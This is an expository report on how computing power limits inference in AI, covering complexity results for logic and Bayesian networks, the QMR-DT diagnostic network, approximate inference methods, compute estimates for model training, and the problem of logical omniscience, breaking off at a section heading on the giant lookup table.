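# Computing power in AI: the limits it sets on inference and its share in progress

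## What inference is and what it costs

Inference is working out what follows, or how probable something is, from what a reasoner already represents. A medical program that stores the links between diseases and symptoms performs inference when it computes how likely pneumonia is in a patient with a fever. Each step of the computation takes time, so a reasoner may have all the information a question requires and still fail to reach the answer in time for it to be useful. Computing power, or *compute*, determines how many steps the reasoner can carry out in the time available. This raises the theoretical question of how tightly compute limits what a reasoner can do, and the historical question of how much of the progress in artificial intelligence (AI) came from more compute and how much from better ideas about using it.

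People easily overlook the difference between knowing something and knowing what follows from it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, by the computer scientist Aaronson (2011), opens with a remark by Alan Turing on this point. Turing called it a fallacy to assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He granted that the assumption is often useful, but it fails badly in some ordinary cases.

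### What a reasoner holds and what it can work out

Suppose a model has thirty yes-or-no variables, which stand for diseases, symptoms and test results that are each present or absent in a patient. A complete description of how they are related would give a probability to every possible combination, of which there are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. Nobody could collect that many numbers from patients. With 64 variables, the case that *Bayesian Networks and Proof-Nets* (2026) mentions, a table of these probabilities would have about 18 billion billion entries.

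A *Bayesian network* avoids writing out the full table. It is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from its parents, the few other variables that directly influence it. Each variable also has a small table giving its probability under every setting of its parents. A yes-or-no variable with k parents needs at most 2ᵏ numbers, so a network of n variables with at most k parents each needs at most n × 2ᵏ. *Knowledge representation and diagnostic inference using Bayesian networks in the medical discourse* (2019) compares this count with the 2ⁿ of the full table. For thirty variables with at most five parents each, the limit is 30 × 32 = 960 numbers. These determine all of the full table's billion entries, and any one entry can be recovered by multiplying thirty probabilities, one from each variable's small table. The saving depends on each variable having few parents. If every variable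 depended directly on all the others, the same formula would give about 16 billion numbers, more than the full table contains.

So the small network represents just as much as the huge table. *Representational power*, or expressiveness, is the usual term for the range of facts or functions that a language or model can express, however much computation it takes to use them. A doctor who knows that a patient has a fever might use the network to find the probability of pneumonia. With fever and pneumonia both set to true, the other 28 of the thirty variables can take any of 2²⁸ combinations of values, about 268 million. The direct method multiplies thirty numbers for each combination and adds up the results, then repeats this with pneumonia absent so that the two totals can be compared. Answering this one question from a model of 960 numbers therefore takes roughly half a billion products. *Solving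 #SAT and Bayesian Inference with Backtracking Search* (2014) describes the task in the same way, as setting the variables whose values the question supplies and summing the product over all the rest.

*Probabilistic Inferences in Bayesian Networks* (2010) describes algorithms that are more efficient than the direct method because they pass information between the small tables and never build the large one. They are very fast on some networks, but nobody has found a way to make them fast on every network.

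The same difficulty arises without probability. *The Tradeoff between Expressiveness and Tractability* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005), a set of lecture slides on how to store knowledge in a form a program can reason with, shows this with school algebra. Two linear equations in x and y are easy to solve. But if one of them is replaced with an either-or, such as "x + 2y = 4 or 3x − y = 7", the standard method has to work through both cases. Thirty such either-ors produce about a billion systems of equations.

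Filling the gaps in what a reasoner knows would not necessarily make inference easier. Brachman and Levesque give the statements "p or q", "not p or q", and "not p or not q". Together they imply that p is false and q is true, which leaves nothing unknown about either variable. But none of the three states either answer, so a reasoner may have to try cases to find them. This is quick with two variables, but with thousands it may take longer than anyone has. One could store "not p" and "q" and look them up, but a store limited to such facts cannot record "p or q" when that is all anyone knows. Brachman and Levesque conclude that even a little extra expressive power can greatly increase the computation inference requires.

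### How the cost grows

Computer scientists describe how much computation a method needs by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers the way children learn it takes about n² steps. This is *polynomial* growth, in which n is raised to a fixed power. In *exponential* growth, n is itself the power. For example, if a problem with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, each added variable doubles the work. A problem is *tractable* if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows polynomially with n.

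Running times show that the difference matters in practice. In *Computers and Intractability*, the standard textbook on the subject, Garey and Johnson (1979) calculated them for a machine that takes a millionth of a second per step. They also calculated how much larger a problem the machine could finish in an hour if it became a thousand times faster.

| Steps needed | n = 30 | n = 40 | n = 50 | n = 60 | Gain from a machine 1,000 times faster |
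|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 0.0009 seconds | 0.0016 seconds | 0.0025 seconds | 0.0036 seconds | 31.6 times the size |
| n³ | 0.027 seconds | 0.064 seconds | 0.125 seconds | 0.216 seconds | 10 times the size |
| n⁵ | 24.3 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 13 minutes | 3.98 times the size |
| 2ⁿ | 17.9 minutes | 12.7 days | 35.7 years | 366 centuries | 9.97 added to the size |

In the last entry of the bottom row, ten doublings use up the whole thousandfold improvement, because a thousand is very nearly 2¹⁰. If a hospital's computer could handle at most thirty variables in an hour by the direct method, a computer a thousand times faster would handle forty, and another thousandfold gain would bring it to fifty. For a method that needs n² steps, a single thousandfold gain multiplies the size of the problem by more than thirty. The benefit of faster hardware therefore depends on the method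 it runs. Garey and Johnson observe that most exponential methods are variations on exhaustive search, while polynomial ones generally rest on deeper insight into the problem's structure. Such an insight can sometimes move a problem from the bottom row of the table to the top, which faster hardware cannot do.

Whether a method takes polynomial or exponential time is a rough guide to whether it is practical. Aaronson points out that a method needing 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster than one needing n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at any size people care about. Such running times rarely come up, though he considers the reason an open question in the field. An exponential method can also be faster on small problems. For example, 2ⁿ is smaller than n⁵ up to about n = 20.

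A more serious reservation is that these figures describe the *worst case*, the largest number of steps that any problem of a given size demands. Most problems of that size may need far fewer. The simplex method, a procedure for finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints, takes exponential time on certain examples but has been fast in practice. In 1979 Garey and Johnson thought such exceptions were rare and knew of no way to predict them. Theorists have since studied the average case, and according to Aaronson almost all of them believe that some problems are hard on average too. But an average depends on which problems are counted, and he concedes that it is difficult to say what "the problems that normally arise in practice" are. This matters for AI because a useful reasoner only has to cope with the problems it actually meets.

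For many important problems, nobody knows which row of the table they belong in. A completed grid for a large Sudoku is quick to check, but finding one may be very slow. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a solution that a machine can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Researchers prove this by *reduction*, a quick procedure that translates any instance of one problem into an instance of another. No one has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, or proved that none exists. Aaronson reports that essentially all specialists work on the assumption that none does. Garey and Johnson call a problem *intractable* only if no polynomial-time method can solve it. In the looser sense that matters for practice, a problem is intractable when nobody knows such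 a method.

In *counting problems*, the task is to find how many solutions there are, rather than whether there is one, as in NP problems. Counting is never easier, because knowing the number of solutions also tells you whether one exists. A search can stop at the first solution, while a count must include them all. The pneumonia question is a weighted count, because answering it means adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that fit what the doctor knows. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general.

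### Compute as a quantity

Researchers count arithmetic operations to compare the computation done on different machines and in different decades. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines one *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. Compute in this sense is a total number of operations, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warns against confusing it with a machine's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

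*Training compute* is the computation a developer uses once, to produce a model. Companies often do not publish it, so others estimate it. *Estimation*, the documentation for the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI models, describes two ways to do so. The first starts from the hardware. Training iGPT-L, one version of the 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. The chip can perform 125 trillion operations per second at its peak, and Epoch assumes that it ran at 30 per cent of that during training, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The second starts from the model, and multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of pieces of training data and then by six. Six is the number of operations each connection takes for each piece of data. One multiplication and one addition happen when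 the data passes forward through the model, and four more operations happen in the backward pass that works out the corrections.

*Inference compute* is the computation a model or program uses each time it produces an answer or a move. In the AI industry, "inference" has come to mean running a finished model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word that way. Running a language model requires only the forward pass, so by the same arithmetic it takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or a fragment of one). Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while an answer of a thousand tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, a thirty-billionth as much. If the same model first writes 50,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, its *chain of thought*, the answer takes about fifty times as much compute.

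Published figures for training compute are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence ranges extend in either direction by a factor of 3 for its best estimates, 10 for middling ones, and 31 for those it labels speculative. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, is in the speculative group because its estimate relies on secondhand reports.

### Two claims

This report examines two claims. The first is that what a reasoner can achieve depends on how much inference it can do as well as on what it knows, and that for many questions it is limited more by inference than by knowledge. The second is that growth in compute, more than new ideas, has been the main driver of progress in AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the second claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers a milder version, in which the advances of the past decade came largely from larger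 training runs, and the more recent ones increasingly from better training after the initial run and from extra compute at the time of use.

The claim that computing power limits inference leads naturally to the claim about its share in past progress. If inference is the bottleneck, a faster machine can work out more from the same knowledge in the same time, so greater speed makes it more capable.

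The fact that computing power limits inference does not show that more computing power was the main driver of AI's progress, because the limit also eases when somebody finds a method that needs fewer steps. The most severe form of the limit even counts against hardware as the explanation. If the computation required doubles with each added variable, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time, so faster chips could not plausibly account for seventy years of progress. For computing power to have been the main driver, AI must have advanced mostly on problems where the required computation grows more slowly, or where a good guess can replace an exact answer. Computing power used in training also changes what a model represents, as well as how far it can reason, so it could have driven progress even if finished models had always had enough computing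 power for inference. Deciding whether computing power was the main driver also requires some measure of what ideas contributed.

These claims rest on several kinds of evidence. A proof covers every machine and every future program of the type it describes, but most of the relevant proofs depend on unproved conjectures such as the one about NP, and they concern worst cases and very large problems, so they don't establish how hard everyday problems are. The historical record shows which methods won and when, but it is hard to tell why from the record because hardware, data, funding and ideas all grew together. An experiment that holds the method fixed and varies the compute isolates the effect of compute, but only for the system and range tested. Statistical analyses of hundreds of models can estimate compute's share of progress, but they inherit the errors in the compute figures and depend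 on the formula the analyst chose. Observing AI laboratories shows what researchers do when compute is scarce and what they buy when it is plentiful, but outsiders see only part of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how companies develop their most advanced models, especially those used only internally.

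## Proofs that general reasoning is intractable

In the 1980s, designers of AI programs often included a separate component that stored knowledge and used it to answer queries. A robot's planning program might query this component to check whether it was raining, and wait for the result before acting. Levesque and Brachman (1985) analyzed what such a component would have to compute in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, and concluded that it could not be both fully general and reliably fast.

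### Logic and incomplete knowledge

A reasoning component holds a set of sentences, its knowledge base, and must determine whether a new sentence is true in every situation where the whole knowledge base is true. If the sentences can use all of *first-order logic*, the standard formal language with "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", no program can answer every such question correctly, even with unlimited time. Without "all" and "some", the language is *propositional logic*, and a program can try all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false for n basic statements. The new sentence follows from the knowledge base unless some combination makes the knowledge base true and the sentence false. Checking for such a combination is a case of *satisfiability*, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false makes a formula true.

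Levesque and Brachman traced the difficulty to incomplete knowledge. In one of their examples, a university database lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. If the list is complete, a program can find the number of courses by counting entries. Suppose instead that the program is also given the facts that csc148 or csc149 or both are computer science courses, and that csc373 is the only computer science course with an odd number. The second fact rules out csc149, so csc148 must be a computer science course, which makes three. Counting entries would not give that answer. An ordinary database avoids the problem because it cannot store an either-or fact. For Levesque and Brachman, first-order logic is useful in such systems mainly because it lets people leave out details they do not know.

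Each either-or fact can double the number of cases, as it did with the equations in the previous section. If a school's records show only that each of n pupils takes either French or German, 2ⁿ class lists are possible. A question about one pupil involves only two cases, but a question that depends on all the choices together, such as whether a timetable clash is unavoidable, may require a program to check as many as 2ⁿ lists. Good methods rule out many lists at once, but for some sets of facts nobody knows a method that checks far fewer than 2ⁿ.

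Removing "or" from a language does not necessarily make reasoning in it tractable. In *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (1984), Brachman and Levesque studied a language for describing types of people and things that has neither "or" nor "not". Apart from simple names such as "doctor", it has only four constructs.

| Construct | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
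| AND | (AND person male) | a male person |
| SOME | (SOME child) | something with at least one child |
| ALL | (ALL child doctor) | something whose children are all doctors |
| RESTR | (RESTR child male) | a child who is male, in other words a son |

The task, which researchers call *subsumption*, is to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. For instance, anyone who fits "person whose children are all rich doctors" also fits "person whose children are all doctors". A program that can do this can place a new description in a hierarchy of more general and more specific ones.

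Without RESTR, classification is easy, taking about n² steps for descriptions of length n. The program merges nested ANDs, gathers everything a description requires of children, of friends and so on, and then checks whether each piece of the general description has a match in the specific one. Brachman and Levesque proved that adding RESTR makes the same task intractable.

RESTR brings case-by-case reasoning back. Suppose a person fits two descriptions: every friend of hers who has a child is a doctor, and every friend of hers whose children are all rich is a doctor. It follows that all her friends are doctors. A friend with a child is a doctor by the first description. A friend without children is a doctor by the second, because he has no child who isn't rich. Neither description yields the conclusion alone, and a program that matches them piece by piece will miss it. To reach the conclusion,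 a program has to consider friends with and without children separately. Brachman and Levesque's proof uses this kind of construction to translate any propositional formula into descriptions, so a fast method for subsumption would also be a fast method for satisfiability.

They called the sudden change a "computational cliff" and warned that intuition is a poor guide to where it occurs. They also tried adding one construct for "at least n" and another for chains of relations. With both, the language can express descriptions such as "a person with at least two grandchildren", which seem more complex than "son", yet classification stays fast.

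Levesque and Brachman granted that parallel machines and better theorem provers would answer more questions, but argued that neither could guarantee an answer in time. A designer could guarantee a reply by setting a time limit, after which the program answers "unknown". However, the program's conclusions would then depend on the details of its theorem prover as well as on what it knows, so a user would find them very hard to predict.

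### Probability and counting

Formally, a Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows never form a cycle, and it defines the probability of any complete combination of values as the product of one entry from each variable's table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof shows that a small enough network can still encode a hard logical problem. The construction works on any formula, and an example with three variables is enough to follow it. Suppose a hospital has three doctors, Ann, Ben and Cal, and three rules for the night shift:

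1. Ann or Ben works.
2. Ann does not work, or Cal does.
3. At least one of the three has the night off.

aimacode's *Investigate the complexity of exact inference*, a textbook exercise, suggests a network with one variable for each basic statement, one for each rule, and one for "all the rules hold". Each doctor's variable has no parents and is true with probability ½, as if a coin decided who works. Each rule's variable has as parents the doctors whom the rule mentions, and its table contains only ones and zeros: one where the rule holds, zero where it fails. The final variable is true exactly when all three rules hold.

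There are eight possible rotas, each with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. The probability that the final variable is true is the sum of the probabilities of the rotas that break no rule.

| Who works | Rule broken | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1 | 0 |
| Cal | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | none | ⅛ |
| Ben and Cal | none | ⅛ |
| Ann | 2 | 0 |
| Ann and Cal | none | ⅛ |
| Ann and Ben | 2 | 0 |
| Ann, Ben and Cal | 3 | 0 |

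The probability is ⅜, and multiplying it by the eight possible rotas gives 3, the number of rotas that satisfy the rules. With n doctors, the number of solutions is the probability times 2ⁿ. This probability is above zero exactly when the rules have a solution, so anyone who could compute it quickly for every network could also solve satisfiability quickly, which makes inference NP-hard.

This argument works only if the translation is also quick. If a single final variable had every rule as a parent, its table would grow exponentially with the number of rules. A chain of extra variables avoids this, because each one combines the result so far with just one more rule. A thousand rules that mention three doctors each then need tables with about 12,000 rows in total. Since the network is small and easy to write down, all the difficulty lies in doing inference with it.

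Exact inference is at least as hard as counting solutions, because its answer gives the number of solutions. Counting problems of this kind form the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which theorists believe is much harder than NP. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) notes that a program with instant access to such counts could efficiently solve every problem in a large family that includes NP.

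### Approximate answers

A doctor diagnosing pneumonia can usually manage with an approximate probability. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximate answers are NP-hard to compute in general. They considered two kinds of approximation. If the true probability is p, an *absolute* approximation lies between p − ε and p + ε, where ε is the allowed error. A *relative* approximation lies between p/(1 + ε) and p × (1 + ε), so it must be closer to p when p is smaller.

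The rota network gives a short proof that relative approximation is hard. If the rules have no solution, p is 0 and a relative approximation must also be 0. If they have at least one solution, the approximation must be above 0. A relative approximation therefore shows whether the rules have a solution, however large ε is.

Absolute approximation is easy for the same question. A program can draw ten thousand rotas at random, check how many satisfy the rules, and usually get within one percentage point of p. This does not settle whether a solution exists, because with a hundred doctors a single valid rota has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Absolute approximation becomes hard once something has been observed, such as a patient's symptoms in a diagnosis. In the rota network, the equivalent is asking how likely Ann is to be working, given that all the rules hold. The answer is ⅓, since she works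 in one of the three valid rotas.

Suppose a fast program could answer such questions with an error always below 0.5. It might estimate Ann's probability at 0.6. An estimate of 0.5 or more means that the true probability is above zero, so some valid rota has Ann working. The program fixes Ann as working and estimates Ben's probability. The only valid rota with Ann working has Ben off and Cal on, so Ben's true probability is 0 and the estimate must be below 0.5. The program then fixes Ben as off. Cal's true probability is now 1, so the estimate must be above 0.5, and the program has found a valid rota with three estimates. With n doctors it would need n estimates and a quick check of the result, which would fail if the rules had no solution.

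So any method that guarantees an error below 0.5 can be used to solve satisfiability. A program that always answers "0.5" is never off by more than 0.5, and for arbitrary networks no efficient method can guarantee anything better unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. Dagum and Luby showed that an efficient randomised method could do better with high probability only if randomised programs could solve all of NP efficiently, which theorists also think very unlikely. The same limits apply to theories that treat human judgement as approximate probabilistic inference.

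Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting solutions is intractable even for some formulas on which ordinary deduction is very fast. These include *Horn* formulas, which consist of rules such as "if a and b, then c", and *monotone* formulas, which contain no "not". For example, a monotone formula might require at least one doctor from each of several pairs to be on duty. Finding a valid rota is trivial, because the hospital can put everyone on duty, but nobody knows an efficient way to count the valid rotas.

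Roth found that for most of these restricted formulas even an approximate count is intractable. The pair rules show how this can happen. Suppose each doctor is replaced with k identical copies, and each rule about two doctors now applies to every pairing of a copy of one with a copy of the other. If a group of s doctors can all be off at the same time, exactly those doctors have copies off in (2ᵏ − 1)ˢ of the new rotas. When k is large enough, the rotas that give time off to the largest possible groups vastly outnumber all the rest. A rough estimate of the total would therefore give the largest number of doctors who can be off at once, which is NP-hard to find.

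*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) argues that, of the ways to relax exact counting, only relative approximation with a small chance of failure becomes provably easier for a program that can call on a hypothetical instant satisfiability solver. This matters in practice because real satisfiability solvers handle many large formulas well. The paper also proposes a different approach for decisions that depend on a threshold. For example, a doctor might treat a patient if the probability of pneumonia is above 70 per cent and not if it is below 50. The program has less to work out because the doctor would accept either answer in between.

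Dagum and Luby found a more encouraging result in 1997. For each value of a variable, they took the ratio of its largest to its smallest probability across the settings of the variable's parents. If pneumonia has a probability of 0.001 under one setting and 0.003 under another, the ratio is 3. If the largest such ratio in the network grows no faster than a polynomial in the network's size, a randomised program can compute relative approximations in polynomial time. As Huggins points out, the probabilities themselves may be very small, provided that the ratios are moderate. The rota network does not meet the condition because probabilities in its tables jump from 0 to 1. Hard logical constraints make inference difficult, and a network in which every influence is uncertain is much less able to represent them.

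The guarantee applies when there are only a few observations. Ratios multiply across observations, so many weak pieces of evidence can together have the effect of a strict rule. Thirty observed symptoms with a ratio of 2 each, for example, can produce a combined ratio of about a billion.

### Restricting the language

These proofs all concern methods that must work on every problem. A designer can avoid the intractability by giving up some of that generality, and Levesque and Brachman recommended doing so by limiting what the knowledge base can contain. A database cannot record either-or facts, so answering a question mostly means looking things up. A description language without RESTR is more flexible, and its classifier still takes only about n² steps. Levesque and Brachman did not think any one language was best.

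The main objection came from people who had used such systems. In *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, Doyle and Patil (1991) argue that these restrictions make general-purpose languages useless for general purposes. They list ordinary concepts that the restricted languages of the time could not define. US law allows a person of employable age to work if she is a citizen or a legal immigrant, so defining who may work requires "or". Defining an unemployed person as one who is not employed requires "not". Someone is at risk of infection if she is in contact with a person who is infected or at risk, so the definition refers to itself.

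Users still need these concepts, so they enter them as undefined names. The program cannot classify an undefined name by its meaning, which defeats the purpose of a fast classifier. Doyle and Patil describe an attempt to rebuild ABEL, a program for diagnosing disorders of the body's acid and salt balance, in a restricted language called NIKL. NIKL could classify fewer than a third of ABEL's medical concepts. Developers also rebuilt XPLAIN, a program that explained drug treatments, in NIKL. The original programs shared a notion of cause and could use some of the same software. NIKL could not express much of what they needed, so their developers invented separate workarounds that made the new versions incompatible. Doyle and Patil add that such workarounds can make reasoning intractable again.

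Levesque and Brachman's paper already partly answers the complaint about expressiveness. It describes KRYPTON, a system with a fast classifier for descriptions and a separate theorem prover for everything else. The designers kept full first-order logic but could promise speed only for the classifier. The trade-off therefore remains, since any question that needs the theorem prover may still take too long. Doyle and Patil accept the trade-off too. They propose allowing a fully expressive language, tolerating incomplete answers, and having the program weigh the value of an inference against the resources it would use. They argue persuasively that restrictions did damage in practice, but their proposal gives up the guarantee that Levesque and Brachman wanted.

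### Sparse structure

A designer can also keep the language and look for problems in which each part depends directly on only a few others. Suppose thirty yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each directly influences only the next. A program that calculates the probability of the last variable by the direct method would add up about half a billion combinations for each of its two values. It could instead work along the chain, computing each variable's probabilities from those of the one before. Each of the 29 steps takes four multiplications, so the whole calculation takes 116.

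This is *variable elimination*. In a general network, the program picks a variable, multiplies together all the tables that mention it, and adds up the results over its possible values. What remains is a new table covering the other variables that appeared in those tables. The cost depends on how large these tables become. Let w be the largest number of other variables involved at any step. For n variables with d possible values each, the program needs roughly

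n × dʷ⁺¹

operations. A different order of elimination may give a smaller w, and the smallest w that any order can achieve is the *treewidth* of the network.

A chain has a treewidth of 1. With thirty yes-or-no variables, a treewidth of 5 requires about 30 × 2⁶ = 1,920 operations, and a treewidth of 20 requires about 63 million. The number of operations grows exponentially with the treewidth but only in proportion to the number of variables, so a network with thousands of variables can be easy if its treewidth is small. Finding the best order is itself NP-hard, though simple rules of thumb often give a good one.

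Suermondt and Cooper (1990), in *Probabilistic inference in multiply connected belief networks using loop cutsets*, studied another way to use sparse structure. Inference is much easier in a network with at most one path between any two variables. In a network with loops, a program can fix the values of a few variables that together break every loop, then solve the simpler network that results. It repeats this for every possible setting of those variables and combines the answers. If ten yes-or-no variables are enough to break the loops, it solves 1,024 simple networks. Here too, finding the smallest set of variables is NP-hard.

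These methods give exact answers, but only for networks with the right shape. Theorists have shown that this restriction is hard to avoid. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, exact inference with arbitrary tables is tractable only if the network's treewidth is small.

### The QMR-DT medical network

QMR-DT, a diagnostic network that researchers built around 1990 from an existing medical knowledge base, has a structure that is only partly favourable to inference. It contains about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. Arrows run only from diseases to findings, and the diseases are independent of one another before any findings are known. But a patient may have any combination of diseases, so the direct method would sum over about 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations.

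In the network, each of a patient's diseases has an independent chance of causing a finding. The finding is absent only if none of them causes it. If two of the patient's diseases would cause a fever with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of no fever is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. (The full model also allows for other causes.) The probability that a finding is absent is a product with one factor for each disease, so a program can account for an absent finding by adjusting each disease's probability separately, which takes little computation.

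A finding that is present has probability one minus such a product, and this causes the trouble. Let a and b be the probabilities that fever and cough are absent, given a particular set of diseases. The probability that both are present is

(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab

Each of the four terms is again a product with one factor per disease, so the program can handle it quickly. But every further positive finding doubles the number of terms, so ten positive findings give 1,024 terms and twenty give about a million. David Heckerman's Quickscore algorithm of 1989 uses this expansion.

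Suppose each term takes 600 operations, one for each disease, and a machine performs a trillion operations a second. Twenty positive findings would take less than a thousandth of a second, forty would take 11 minutes, and sixty would take about 22 years. Faster hardware would again add only a few findings. A better algorithm can do much more, even when the problem remains exponential. Heckerman's method, for example, replaced an exponent of 600 with the number of positive findings.

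### Sampling and variational methods

When exact inference takes too long, a program can estimate the answer by simulation. For QMR-DT, it could generate imaginary patients according to the network's probabilities, keep those whose findings match the real patient's, and count how many of those have pneumonia. But a long list of findings may match very few simulated patients. If one patient in a billion has exactly these findings, the program has to simulate about a billion patients to get one match.

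*Likelihood weighting* fixes the findings at their observed values, simulates the diseases, and weights each simulated patient by how well the diseases explain the findings. It discards no simulated patients, but a few may carry nearly all the weight. Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that both methods can take exponential time when the observations are rare.

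Their own algorithm starts with a value for every variable and repeatedly updates one variable at a time. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the network's *dependence value*, which is the product of factors measuring how strongly each variable depends on its parents. With no dependence, the value is 1. Thirty variables with a factor of 1.1 each give a dependence value of about 17, but a factor of 2 each gives about a billion. The method therefore suits networks with weak dependencies. Approximation has a proven advantage on such networks, because exact inference remains NP-hard even when the dependence value is limited to a constant barely above 1.

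*Variational methods* replace the difficult parts of a calculation with simpler ones. In QMR-DT, the probability of a positive finding is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the sum of the contributions of the patient's diseases. The logarithm of this probability, plotted against x, curves downwards, so any tangent lies above it except where they touch. Replacing the curve with a tangent gives an upper bound on the probability that is a product with one factor per disease. The positive finding then takes as little computation as an absent one. Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan applied this idea to QMR-DT in 1999, treating some positive findings exactly and using the bound for the rest.

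The program can adjust the line to tighten the bound, but the bound may still be too loose to be useful. *Inference in Multilayer Networks via Large Deviation Bounds* shows that the quality is predictable in networks where each variable has many parents, because the parents' influences tend to average out. The method gives upper and lower bounds on the probability that converge as the number of parents grows. So a large number of parents, which makes variable elimination impractical, can make approximation more accurate. Dagum and Luby's proof rules out bounds that are both fast and reliably tight on every network, but it still allows methods that exploit a particular kind of network.

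### How common are the hard cases?

All the hardness results describe worst cases, and the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* notes that there is often structure to exploit. Doyle and Patil object to restricted languages on the same grounds. NIKL's classifier could take exponential time in principle, but it responded quickly in practice, partly because so many of its concepts were undefined names. Doyle and Patil argue that few applications need an answer by a strict deadline every time, and that a larger program can interrupt an inference that takes too long.

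Levesque and Brachman had anticipated this argument. A mathematician might let a theorem prover run for months on an open problem, but a robot that needs to find its umbrella cannot wait that long, and a designer who cannot describe the average case cannot promise that the robot will rarely get stuck. Doyle and Patil answer that designers can measure running times in use and revise their estimates as they go. That is reasonable for a system whose work stays much the same, but offers less assurance when the system meets a new kind of problem.

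Doyle and Patil also cite Allen Goldberg's result that hard satisfiability problems are rare and that the average problem takes polynomial time. This result depends on how the problems are chosen. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Levesque found in 1992 that random formulas with three variables per rule are easy when they have few rules per variable, because they have many solutions, and become easier again when they have very many, because contradictions appear early. Formulas in between, at about 4.3 rules per variable, were much harder for the standard method of the time.

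The test cases researchers used for QMR-DT often had many positive findings. Jaakkola and Jordan used 48 cases from a collection of difficult diagnoses, and only four had twenty or fewer positive findings, few enough to compute exact answers for comparison. These patients were not typical, since the cases were meant to challenge experienced doctors. But a diagnostic program is most useful for patients like them, and little can be learned about its performance on hard cases from its average performance on clinic patients with sore throats.

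## Ideal reasoners and reasoners with a budget

Philosophers and economists have usually defined rationality by the answers a reasoner should reach. Its beliefs should obey the laws of probability, and its actions should have the highest expected value. These definitions leave out how long the answers take to compute. By that standard, a diagnostic program is irrational if it settles for a rough estimate for a patient with sixty positive findings, even though the exact calculation in the previous section would take about 22 years.

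### Logical omniscience

A *logically omniscient* reasoner believes every consequence of its beliefs. Probability theory requires this, because if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a perfect probabilistic reasoner must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. But a person who has not computed the digit would sensibly put the probability of a 7 at about 10 per cent.

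A well-known argument for the laws of probability has the same flaw. According to this argument, anyone who breaks them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker can also exploit someone simply by knowing more mathematics. Someone who gives the digit a 10 per cent chance of being 7 will sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. A bookmaker who has computed that the digit is 7 can buy the ticket and be certain to gain 90 cents, and only an omniscient reasoner is safe from such bets.

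Omniscience also makes it impossible to learn anything by thinking. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience, and Aaronson describes it as accounting for people who learn new things without leaving their armchairs. In an example he takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can work out whether 43 × 37 = 1,591, but far fewer can readily name the prime factors of 1,591. Both questions concern the same fact, so it is hard to say whether someone who can easily answer only the first knows it.

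Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Schoolchildren know a fast method for multiplying, while the best known method for factoring an n-digit number takes about 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps. A person can therefore know how to multiply without knowing how to factor. A reasoner who knows a few methods could also combine them into others without end and still not be omniscient. In 1965 the computer scientist Alan Cobham wrote down rules for combining basic operations such as addition and multiplication, and these rules generate exactly the functions that a program can compute in polynomial time. If no fast method for factoring exists, a reasoner could master everything the rules generate and still be unable to factor large numbers.

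Aaronson himself raises two difficulties with this. First, a single question belongs to many families, and how hard it looks depends on which family one puts it in. Whether 432,150 has factors other than 1 and itself is hard to answer if one treats it as any large number, but trivial once one notices that it ends in 0. Second, perfect play on a standard chessboard might take 10⁶⁰ steps, but that is a fixed number, so a theory about how the number of steps grows with the size of the question cannot strictly explain why nobody plays perfectly. Aaronson concludes that complexity theory handles the limiting case, in which questions grow without bound, but has not come close to a satisfying account of knowledge in general.

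### The giant lookup table

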